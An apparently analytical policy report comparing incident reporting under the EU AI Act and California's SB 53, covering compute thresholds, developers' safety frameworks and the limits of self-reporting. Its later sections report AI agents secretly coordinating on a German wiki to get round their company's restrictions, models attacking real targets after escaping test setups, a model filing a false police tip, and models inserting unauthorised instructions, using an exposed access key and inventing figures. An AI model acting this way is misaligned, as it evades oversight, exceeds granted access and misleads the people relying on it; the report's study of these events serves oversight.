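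Suppose a developer in China publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. A software firm in Lyon downloads it, trains it a little further on customer-service records, renames it and sells it to a hospital. Months later, a patient dies because of the model's advice.

Under the AI Act, the Chinese developer became the provider when it uploaded the weights for people in the EU to download, so it must report the death. Its licence doesn't remove this duty. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation, but not if the model has systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains about Meta in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

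The firm in Lyon has changed the model, which could make it a provider too. The European Commission says this happens when a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which here means more than 10^25 operations. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the test becomes a third of the EU's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Light retraining uses thousands of times fewer operations than the first figure and far fewer than the second, so the firm owes no report under Article 55. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

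The original developer will probably never hear about the death, because the model runs under a name the developer wouldn't recognise, on computers it doesn't control, and it receives no logs. The hospital knows what happened but may not know whose model it bought. Only the firm in Lyon is likely to know both the model's origin and what happened, and Article 55 doesn't require it to tell anyone. If the hospital's product counts as a high-risk system, another part of the Act may eventually require a report to a national authority, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027. For now, the firm's best route is the reporting channel the AI Office has opened for downstream companies, according to Mätzler.

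A developer can also shift responsibility by clearly barring others from using or distributing its model in the EU. If a company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the provider. The AI Office then has a company in Europe to question, but that company may know very little about how the model was made.

The one-third threshold is also an odd measure of danger. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the safeguards on an advanced open-weight model can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 3.3 × 10^24 operations in the Commission's test cost about $4.6 million. Removing safeguards, the modification that most obviously makes a model more dangerous, therefore takes around a thousandth of the computing needed to meet the test. The test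 is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. Even then, someone who removes them to commit a crime won't file a notification.

### How SB 53 counts later training

California would not require anyone to report the hospital death, because a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is below the state's threshold. For larger models, whether a report is required depends on the statute's rules for adding up compute.

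SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and other material changes in a model's total, so a developer can't avoid the law by training in stages. If it uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on later training, the model is a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier *developer* depends on how much computing that company itself has used or intends to use. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. The resulting model is a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to report incidents involving the model. A court might attribute the first company's computing to the second, but then a student who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a laptop could also become a frontier developer.

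The EU's rules handle that kind of case better. If the first company used 9 × 10^24 operations and the second added 4 × 10^24, the second would pass the one-third test and become a provider. It would also have to count the computing used to train the original model under the guidelines, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^25 operations and creating a presumption of systemic risk.

If the original developer passed 10^26 on its own, it must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. The statute doesn't settle whether a modified copy is still the original developer's model. This will rarely matter in practice, because a developer has no reporting deadline until it discovers an incident.

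### The defence of thresholds

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company can usually work out before training whether it will be covered, whereas it can only test a model's abilities once the model exists. A Commission spokesperson defended the EU's compute criteria along these lines in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, and noted that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. It would make little sense for each of them to write a systemic risk assessment for a model that someone else built.

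California's legislators gave a second reason, which was to learn about risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the models that cost the most to train, so an office with few staff can learn a lot by closely watching the handful of companies that make them. The legislators also acknowledged in the statute that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks "in the future" and that the state might then need another law.

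That future seems to have arrived for hacking in 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks without help. Its ability was comparable to Mythos Preview's, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee's chairmen have a reason to emphasise the danger, because they want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

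The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission expects this standard to rise as those models improve. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations could therefore argue that it has fallen behind and should leave the systemic-risk category, even if it has all the capabilities that made last spring's best model alarming.

Chinese models are also spreading into ordinary businesses. The House committees took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that much of the use of these models in the American economy is hard to track because companies adapt, rename and embed them. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports regulators' worries that companies may be using open-source software that relies on Chinese models without realising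 it. The savings are large enough that the trend will probably continue. Huxiu reports that Lindy, a software company, cut its AI running costs by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software.

Both reporting systems would probably miss an incident like the one in South Korea in late September and early October 2026, when an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, running on a DeepSeek model. If the same thing happened to banks in Paris or Los Angeles, the banks would not have to report under Article 55 or SB 53 merely because they were attacked with the model, nor would the toolmaker merely because it used the model. DeepSeek might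 have to report if its model passed the relevant threshold and the harm was serious enough, but it would first have to learn that its model was involved.

Thresholds still make sense for deciding who must write long risk assessments, but they are harder to justify for incident reports, which take far less work to prepare. SB 53 partly reflects this difference by applying its incident duty regardless of a developer's revenue. California could also set a lower compute threshold for incidents alone, or ask companies that sell modified models to report serious incidents and name the model they started from. The second change would do more to help officials link related reports, because they could trace failures in differently named products to the same original model.

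The Department of Technology's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, are an obvious place to raise this, but the statute requires the department to favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and companies can apply before training. All three criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, and none helps to identify a capable model trained with little compute.

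## What developers submit and why the submissions are hard to compare

Developers send long documents to the AI Office and short ones to Cal OES. Most of the text is free-form, and developers choose many of the definitions and rating scales themselves. Officials can learn a lot about one company from these documents, but comparing two companies is hard, even when both describe the same kind of risk.

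### The European documents

The *Code of Practice* (2025) lists what signatories must put in each document. The technical documentation is the closest to an ordinary form, because the Code includes a Model Documentation Form that marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or firms that build products on the model. Developers don't have to use the form, but they must record the same information somewhere. For a model with systemic risk, they also keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, evaluations and safeguards. The AI Office sees these records only if it asks for them, and when it asks for items on the form, it must state its purpose and request only what is strictly necessary. An official who wanted the same item from every developer would need a reason that applied to all of them.

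The safety framework explains when the company tests its models, which risk tiers it uses, what safeguards each tier requires, who is responsible, and whether outsiders such as governments influence decisions to go ahead. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Combining these forecasts could show when the industry as a whole expects a dangerous ability to arrive, but each company makes its forecast in terms of its own tiers.

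The model report is much more detailed. The developer must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and outline its plans for the next six months. It must also tell the AI Office about anything that materially changes the "systemic risk landscape", such as a new training technique or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read. An analyst who read only these disclosures in every report might notice an industry-wide trend early. But smaller companies may give less detail, and a developer may sometimes cover several models in one report.

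For serious incidents, the Commission's November 2025 template follows nine items in the Code. The first report covers:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the developer's response
- anything the developer recommends that the authorities do

The developer later adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

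The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). It will help, because every developer answers the same questions, but two engineers can describe the same chain of events in very different words. The Commission issued the template as PDF and Word files, so officials will probably have to copy the answers into a database before they can search them. act legal also expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, officials who count carelessly could mistake three reports on one incident for three incidents. They could also undercount, because the Code lets developers put several similar incidents into one report.

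The Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, *Reporting Template* (2025), is a little easier to process because it has separate fields for a final report on a serious incident and for an event that turned out not to be reportable, as well as yes-or-no boxes on whether the company has reviewed its risk assessment.

### The Californian documents

SB 53 requires an incident report to include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials can easily count incidents by date and by internal use, and they could sort the reasons into the law's four categories. The descriptions are harder to compare because the statute doesn't require the developer to name the model, explain the cause or describe its response. Most developers would presumably name the model, but an analyst can't rely on that.

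The internal-use summary has no required fields, so each large frontier developer decides what to put in it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a fairly substantial report, with evidence from monitoring and from tests of specific ways internal use could go wrong, but another developer could submit a page of general assurances.

A developer may also propose its own reporting schedule. Suppose one company reports every three months and another every six. If the second company reports in July that its models became much better at evading monitoring over the previous six months, Cal OES can't tell whether this happened before or after a similar change that the first company reported for the spring.

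### Cyber offence in four frameworks

Four of the largest developers assess cyber offence, the risk that a model will help people carry out serious cyberattacks or carry them out itself. Their frameworks differ considerably on this risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, defines the risk in almost the same words as the Code. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, sets a single threshold for cyberattacks. Meta rates its models by how much they would contribute to particular catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 sorts capabilities into tiers. Anthropic also writes Risk Reports, which outside experts may review, under a separate voluntary policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model worldwide with safeguards that allow, monitor or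 block cyber requests (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

| Developer | Risk | Threshold | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Three tiers. In Tier 2, the model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks. In Tier 3, it can attack well-defended targets in new ways without human help | Automated tests that approximate a tier, then expert testing and a "holistic judgment" | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
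| Anthropic | Cyber offence, alongside weapons, sabotage and loss of control | Tiers of capability | Evaluation of the model against the tiers | Fable 5: release with filters on cyber requests |
| Google | Helping to develop, prepare or carry out a cyberattack | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "Early warning evaluations", with an alert before the model reaches the level | Release once an internal body accepts the remaining risk, with a written safety case if the model has reached the level |
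| Meta | Contributing substantially to a specified catastrophic outcome | Moderate or lower, high, or critical | No fixed set; Meta chooses tests to suit the model and usually runs them without safeguards | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves release or asks for more work |

Officials could collect what all four companies write about cyber risk, the first column, without much trouble, because the companies mean roughly the same thing by it. Other risks are harder to combine. OpenAI's "loss of control" category includes conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. Anthropic pairs loss of control with sabotage by AI. Google has no category of that name, but it has a "stealth and situational awareness" level for models that might undermine human control, in a domain that also covers AI speeding up AI research. If a Google model reached that level,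 an official would have to decide whether to record it as a loss-of-control risk.

The thresholds can't be pooled. A model that automates thousands of small thefts could reach OpenAI's Tier 2 by removing a bottleneck for small criminal groups, yet fall short of Google's level if the total harm isn't severe. The companies also use different baselines. Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI, for Tier 1, compares the model's help with publicly available resources, which improve every year.

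Submissions are even harder to compare when developers use the same word for different things. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) concluded that the company could not rule out "high" cyber risk without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. An official entering a single "cyber rating" in a spreadsheet could justify either one. OpenAI also uses "high" in an older framework, but to describe a model's ability to cause cyber harm rather than the risk that remains after safeguards.

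Test results are more promising, provided that someone runs the same test on every model in the same way. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares two Meta models this way with one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On a test of refusing severe cyber misuse, all five scored between 94.9 and 99.6. On another, called Cyber Misuse, the scores ran from 7.2 for Meta's newest model to 59.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Whoever picks the test therefore has a lot of influence over the comparison. Meta picked the tests for a table that included its competitors, which is a good reason for the AI Office to choose its own tests.

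Test scores also depend on how developers count refusals. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes because a model that declines a task might still be able to do it. Suppose a model gets 100 hacking tasks, completes 60, fails 20 and refuses 20. OpenAI's method gives it 80%. A developer that counts refusals as failures would report 60%, and one that leaves them out would report 75%. The Code requires model reports to explain how the developer scored its tests, so an analyst who also had the raw counts could convert the figures to a common scoring method.

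An official can easily record that all four companies released a model in a given quarter, but the reasons for those decisions are harder to interpret, partly because some depend on what competitors do. Google's framework allows it to consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for any one company, but if every developer reasons this way, each can correctly conclude that its own release changes little, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. An official could see this by reading several model reports together, but not from any single one.

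### What pooling would take

To combine these documents properly, officials would need a shared list of risks, a common severity scale, exact model and version names, and a measure of how much people use each model.

The Code supplies most of the shared list. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists capabilities and tendencies that could serve as tags, such as evading oversight or colluding with other AI systems. But the nine items for an incident report don't include a risk category, so the analyst would have to assign one, and two analysts might assign different categories to the same incident.

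The Code has no severity scale. Developers may express a risk as a word like "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities and losses in euros, and there's no reliable way to convert one into another. The incident deadlines sort events by type of harm, but they're a poor substitute for a scale because the same deadline applies to one death and to a thousand. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's restrictions, and Mitchell reports that it is meant for governments as well as companies. It covers only one kind of failure, but it suggests that developers can agree on common ratings for some things.

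The required identifiers are incomplete. An incident report must name the model, and a model report must describe the versions on the market. But under the Code, a "model" can include many versions with different tools and safeguards. If a developer changes its safeguards every week and reports an incident from some time in March, an analyst can't tell from the name alone which safeguards failed. The nine items don't specifically include the version or the names of outside software involved, which an official would need to link the logging failures in the earlier example.

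The biggest gap is exposure, meaning how much a model is used. Model reports describe how people use a model, and the Code recognises the number of users as a source of risk but doesn't require developers to report a figure. Suppose one developer reports six incidents from a model that carried out 3 billion tasks, and another reports two from a model that carried out 100 million. The first has three times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per billion tasks, against 20 per billion for the second. Both rates are rough because there are so few incidents, but they reverse the ranking by raw count. For internal use, the number of users would mean very little, and the hours that agents worked without supervision would be a better measure.

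SB 53 does not require any of these four things in a form Cal OES could use directly, although its four incident categories could serve as a very short list of risks.

### The argument for flexible formats

Developers have good reasons to resist a fixed reporting form. AI testing is a young field, which is why Meta says it doesn't apply the same evaluations to every model. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and Google expects its framework to change substantially. If the Commission had required a particular test of hacking ability in 2025, developers might still be reporting near-perfect scores on it long after it had stopped distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

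Forms also direct attention to the items they list, so a safety team with forty boxes to fill in may give less thought to a danger that fits none of them. To reduce this risk, the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and recognises new methods that work at least as well as the usual ones.

But flexibility also makes it hard to compare a company's reports over time. Anthropic (2026) went from version 3.0 of its scaling policy in February to version 3.3 in May, which revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In April, Google introduced a lower kind of threshold and merged two areas of risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) calls that update an improvement overall, but criticises the framework for still relying on Google's internal judgment with little outside accountability. If a company's rating falls between two reports, either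 the model has become safer or the company has changed its threshold. The Code requires a log of changes with each update, so an analyst should be able to work out which happened.

A sensible compromise would standardise the facts developers report while leaving them free to choose their methods and develop better tests. Every developer could report the model version, the amount of use, the tests it ran, and a yes or no on whether it could rule out the model reaching the next threshold the developer had set. It could then explain its reasoning in any format. Aviation and financial regulators already use common forms of this sort.

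Some of the remaining differences may narrow without new law. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the first guidance in its series on safety frameworks to focus on a single area of risk. In October, the European Commission's publications office released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed checklist for one part of the safety framework. It covers who in a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks risk. These roles are much easier to standardise than judgements of danger, but the checklist shows how officials could add structure one field at a time.

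### The Midas Project's complaints

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and requires the developer to follow it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of not following its framework.

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, an older policy that it still uses. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It admitted that its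 wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

A second complaint followed in September, when the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although its new Frontier Governance Framework describes tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The Midas Project says that framework contains no assessment of loss of control, a danger the summer's escapes had made prominent. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation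 of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements.

OpenAI has some defense for the missing tiers, because its framework commits it to using them "where appropriate and practicable" and to recording its results in a model report, without clearly promising to publish a tier for every model. The AI Office may therefore have ratings the public has never seen. The missing loss-of-control assessment is harder to defend. OpenAI's framework treats the model report as the transparency report that California requires, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it publishes that report.

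Even if OpenAI broke no rule, its two scales make it harder for officials to compare companies. "Critical" in the older framework and Tier 3 in the newer one both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks largely by itself, so they may well be equivalent, but only OpenAI can confirm that.

The disputes also show why frameworks that companies write themselves may become less informative. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, and a promise to assign every model a tier is much easier to violate than a promise to do so "as appropriate". This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, and vague commitments are even harder to compare than specific ones. Requiring companies to fill in a short list of fields would remove much of that incentive.

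### Proposals for a common format

The frameworks already have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies components that twelve developers' policies share. METR (2025) has also drafted a model safety framework organised around the Code's four risks, with tiers for each. Companies that adopted it would at least use the same headings, though one company's Tier 2 might still differ from another's.

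In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would go further. It would require frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, to publish the results, and to answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. Every developer would then test for the same risks, and the agency could presumably insist on comparable evidence.

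Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office should standardise the points at which developers make value judgements. For example, she treats OpenAI's handling of refusals as a choice between overestimating a model's abilities and missing some of them, though it looks like a technical detail. She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra after monitoring of its reasoning had become less reliable, and Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. She accepts that such decisions may be defensible, but objects that developers don't have to identify them as decisions, which makes them hard to challenge.

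Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the steps in a model's life at which such choices arise. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it. She would leave the decisions to developers because she considers fixed safety standards too optimistic while the technology is changing so quickly. The AI Office could still see which choices are common, which companies are regular outliers, and why.

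This would make developers' choices comparable, but it wouldn't measure how dangerous their models are. Two companies could record the same policy on refusals and still use hacking tests of very different difficulty. A company could write one bland sentence under every heading, since the AI Office would set no standard for a good justification. But a field showing how each developer counts refusals would let an analyst see that scores of 60% and 80% might describe equally capable models. The AI Office could also start without waiting for developers, because her three examples all come from public documents.

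## What developer self-reporting misses

Even if every developer used the same form, officials would learn only about the events that developers report. A company has to notice what its model did, decide that the event fits a legal definition, and send the report. Events drop out at each step, so the number of reports that reach the AI Office or Cal OES depends on the companies' habits as well as on how often their models misbehave.

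### Why reports can rise while events fall

The steps multiply:

reports = events × share detected × share classified as reportable × share filed

Suppose a year has 100 events that an official would want to know about. Developers detect 60% of them, classify 20% of the detected events as reportable, and file 90% of the required reports. The next year only 80 events happen, but better monitoring raises the detected share to 90%.

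| | Events | Detected | Classified as reportable | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 60 | 12 | about 11 |
| Second year | 80 | 72 | about 14 | about 13 |

The number of reported events rises by 20% in a year when the actual number falls by 20%, because developers have become better at monitoring their AI. An official who saw only the reported count would think that AI had become more dangerous.

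Comparisons between companies go wrong in the same way. Say two developers have 50 events each. The first detects 80% of them, and its cautious lawyers classify 40% of those as reportable, so it files 16 reports. The second detects 40% and classifies 10% of those as reportable, so it files two. The more careful company then appears to have had eight times as many events. Adjusting for how much people use each model wouldn't fix this, because the report counts would still reflect differences in detection and classification.

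In the first year of the example, perfect filing would add only one report, while classifying every detected event as reportable would bring the total to 54. A penalty for not filing a report that is clearly due therefore addresses the smallest of the three losses, at least with these invented figures.

The formula is a simplification because each share varies with severity. A death is much more likely than a near miss to get through all the steps, so a count of deaths is more trustworthy than a count of escapes from tests. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. A yearly count that averages 11 will often fall between 8 and 14 even if nothing changes about the events or the companies.

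### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI began leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers. While working on tasks set by OpenAI, they used the pages to swap answers and ways round the company's restrictions. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents started posting on 24 May, a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week in mid-June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry of activity at the start of July.

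The public heard nothing until September. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. One of the researchers runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit.

It is unclear whether OpenAI missed the activity or noticed it and kept quiet. The Next Web treats it as a failure of detection because outsiders found it. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers also saw visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, after which the agents abruptly stopped. The researchers inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had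 known for weeks before the story appeared. If the researchers are right, OpenAI detected the activity in about a month, and the failure came at the next step, when someone had to decide how to classify it.

Volunteers soon found more. Fortune (2026) reported another 12 websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported likely activity on at least 14 sites, much of it unconfirmed. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki.

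How much a company detects depends heavily on how hard it looks. Anthropic began reviewing records of its models' tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the company had failed to recognise them for about three months. The search covered 481 million transcripts and turned up four incidents (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

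Anthropic's rate works out to one incident per 120 million transcripts. If another developer searched 2 million transcripts and reported no incidents, that result would be almost uninformative, since the expected number at Anthropic's rate is about 0.02. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to state how much they searched. That figure would be easy to include in a report and would do more than any other to make two companies' counts comparable.

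### "Misalignment" and other labels

OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September. It described the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for reporting such episodes. The description is accurate, but neither law's definition of a reportable incident includes "misalignment" as a category, so the description doesn't settle whether OpenAI was required to report the episode.

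As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, the episode fits neither of the two most likely categories in the Code of Practice, security breaches and serious harm. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable damage. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. A developer that agreed with Olejnik might think the five-day deadline applied, while one that agreed with OpenAI might think it had no deadline.

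Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report with the AI Office, but would not say when. If OpenAI filed in June or July, self-reporting worked and the public didn't know. If it filed after Reuters published, the AI Office learned from the news agency's story that unauthorised activity had gone on for two months. Only OpenAI and the Commission know which happened, so nobody else can use the case to judge how well the EU's system works.

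A developer can also honestly report the same incident as either an IT error or misaligned model behavior. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic also studied how the models had behaved. When it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and Anthropic concluded that the models' actions were misaligned. A developer that hadn't studied the models' behavior would have had only the configuration mistake to report.

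### Late reports

In October, Anthropic published an account of other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In the best-known case, on 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

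That is 81 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. The police could not have been expected to find it themselves, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

Most of those 81 days may have passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer could take eleven weeks to find an event and still report it on time, even though one that found it immediately and reported it three weeks later would be late. The false tip hurt nobody and probably fell outside both laws, but a serious event could go unnoticed for weeks.

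Delay also distorts yearly figures. If an event on 15 December came to light 81 days later, on 6 March, it would be missing from any count compiled in January. The latest year in a series will therefore nearly always look better than it was. Officials can correct for this by recording when each event happened, when the developer discovered it and when the report came in, and then revising old totals. The only date SB 53 requires in a report is "the date" of the incident.

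### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer's report to a regulator can also be used as evidence against it. Mission Local reports that after OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face incident, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Police publicly rebuked Anthropic after it voluntarily disclosed the false tip. Any companies that said nothing about similar events avoided this kind of response.

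Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that efforts to examine a broader pattern of agent activity had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Either way, ordinary legal caution would weigh against an internal investigation, because its findings can become evidence.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information. This makes both vague and early reports risky, since a company knows least in the first days after an incident. A developer that isn't sure whether it owes a report may prefer to wait until its account is complete. The Code's system of a short first report followed by updates reduces this problem, as long as the AI Office treats gaps in the first report as normal. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is much less than a frontier developer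 could lose in a lawsuit.

Regulators have one strong threat: the event may become public anyway. Once Reuters got the wiki story, the coverage focused more on OpenAI's silence than on what the agents had done. The strength of this threat depends on how likely it is that someone outside the company's management finds out and is free to talk.

### Employees, the public and outside investigators

Employees usually know about problems first. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that protects staff who raise concerns about safety, including AI safety. People familiar with the wiki episode nevertheless told Reuters about it, and said that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet.

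SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees of frontier developers only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs training jobs and notices strange traffic may well not be covered. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't name Cal OES, so the office that counts incidents might never learn what a whistleblower disclosed.

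The EU's AI Office has opened reporting channels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with AI providers can report violations securely. Firms that build products on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider, and anyone can complain about providers of the AI systems that the office supervises.

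All of these channels take reports of alleged *infringements*, so they don't suit someone who has only seen something odd. The moderator of DseWiki noticed the agents three months before the press did. To use a complaint form, the moderator would have had to realise that the spam came from AI agents, work out whose they were, and argue that the owner had broken the AI Act. Cal OES's portal has a similar problem. It takes public reports of critical safety incidents, and two months of messages on a programming wiki don't look like one. A form that asked only "what did you see, where and when?" would be far more useful to an office trying to link events, though it would also bring in a lot of ordinary spam.

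Outside investigators can see more than the public, but on terms the company sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But the inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Nearly all the activity on the wiki took place before that period. OpenAI says the wiki activity and the intrusion were unrelated, which may be true, but investigators could have checked if the inquiry had covered a longer period.

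David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access, so they have to consider how hard to push it. The worry is fair, though the METR report was fairly critical. A better arrangement would let a regulator choose the investigators and the dates.

The people who found the wiki didn't need permission, because they worked from public pages and server logs. But their method is more likely to catch some developers' agents than others. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". If another developer's agents had used neutral names or talked to one another on a private server, the researchers might have found nothing or been unable to tell whose agents they were. The long list of sites tied to OpenAI is good evidence about OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's competitors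 have a better record.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In early September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing such events, and it did so on 16 September. Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks a case should be disclosed, the employee can take it to senior leadership.

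The first six reports came out the same day. In one, a model in training had added unauthorised instructions to its own working summaries, 27 of them by OpenAI's count. In another, a model found and used someone's exposed access key, then invented earnings figures when it still could not get the real ones. According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), all six concerned unreleased research models or training runs. SB 53 and the AI Act are least likely to cover such events, so the framework adds information that neither office could count on receiving.

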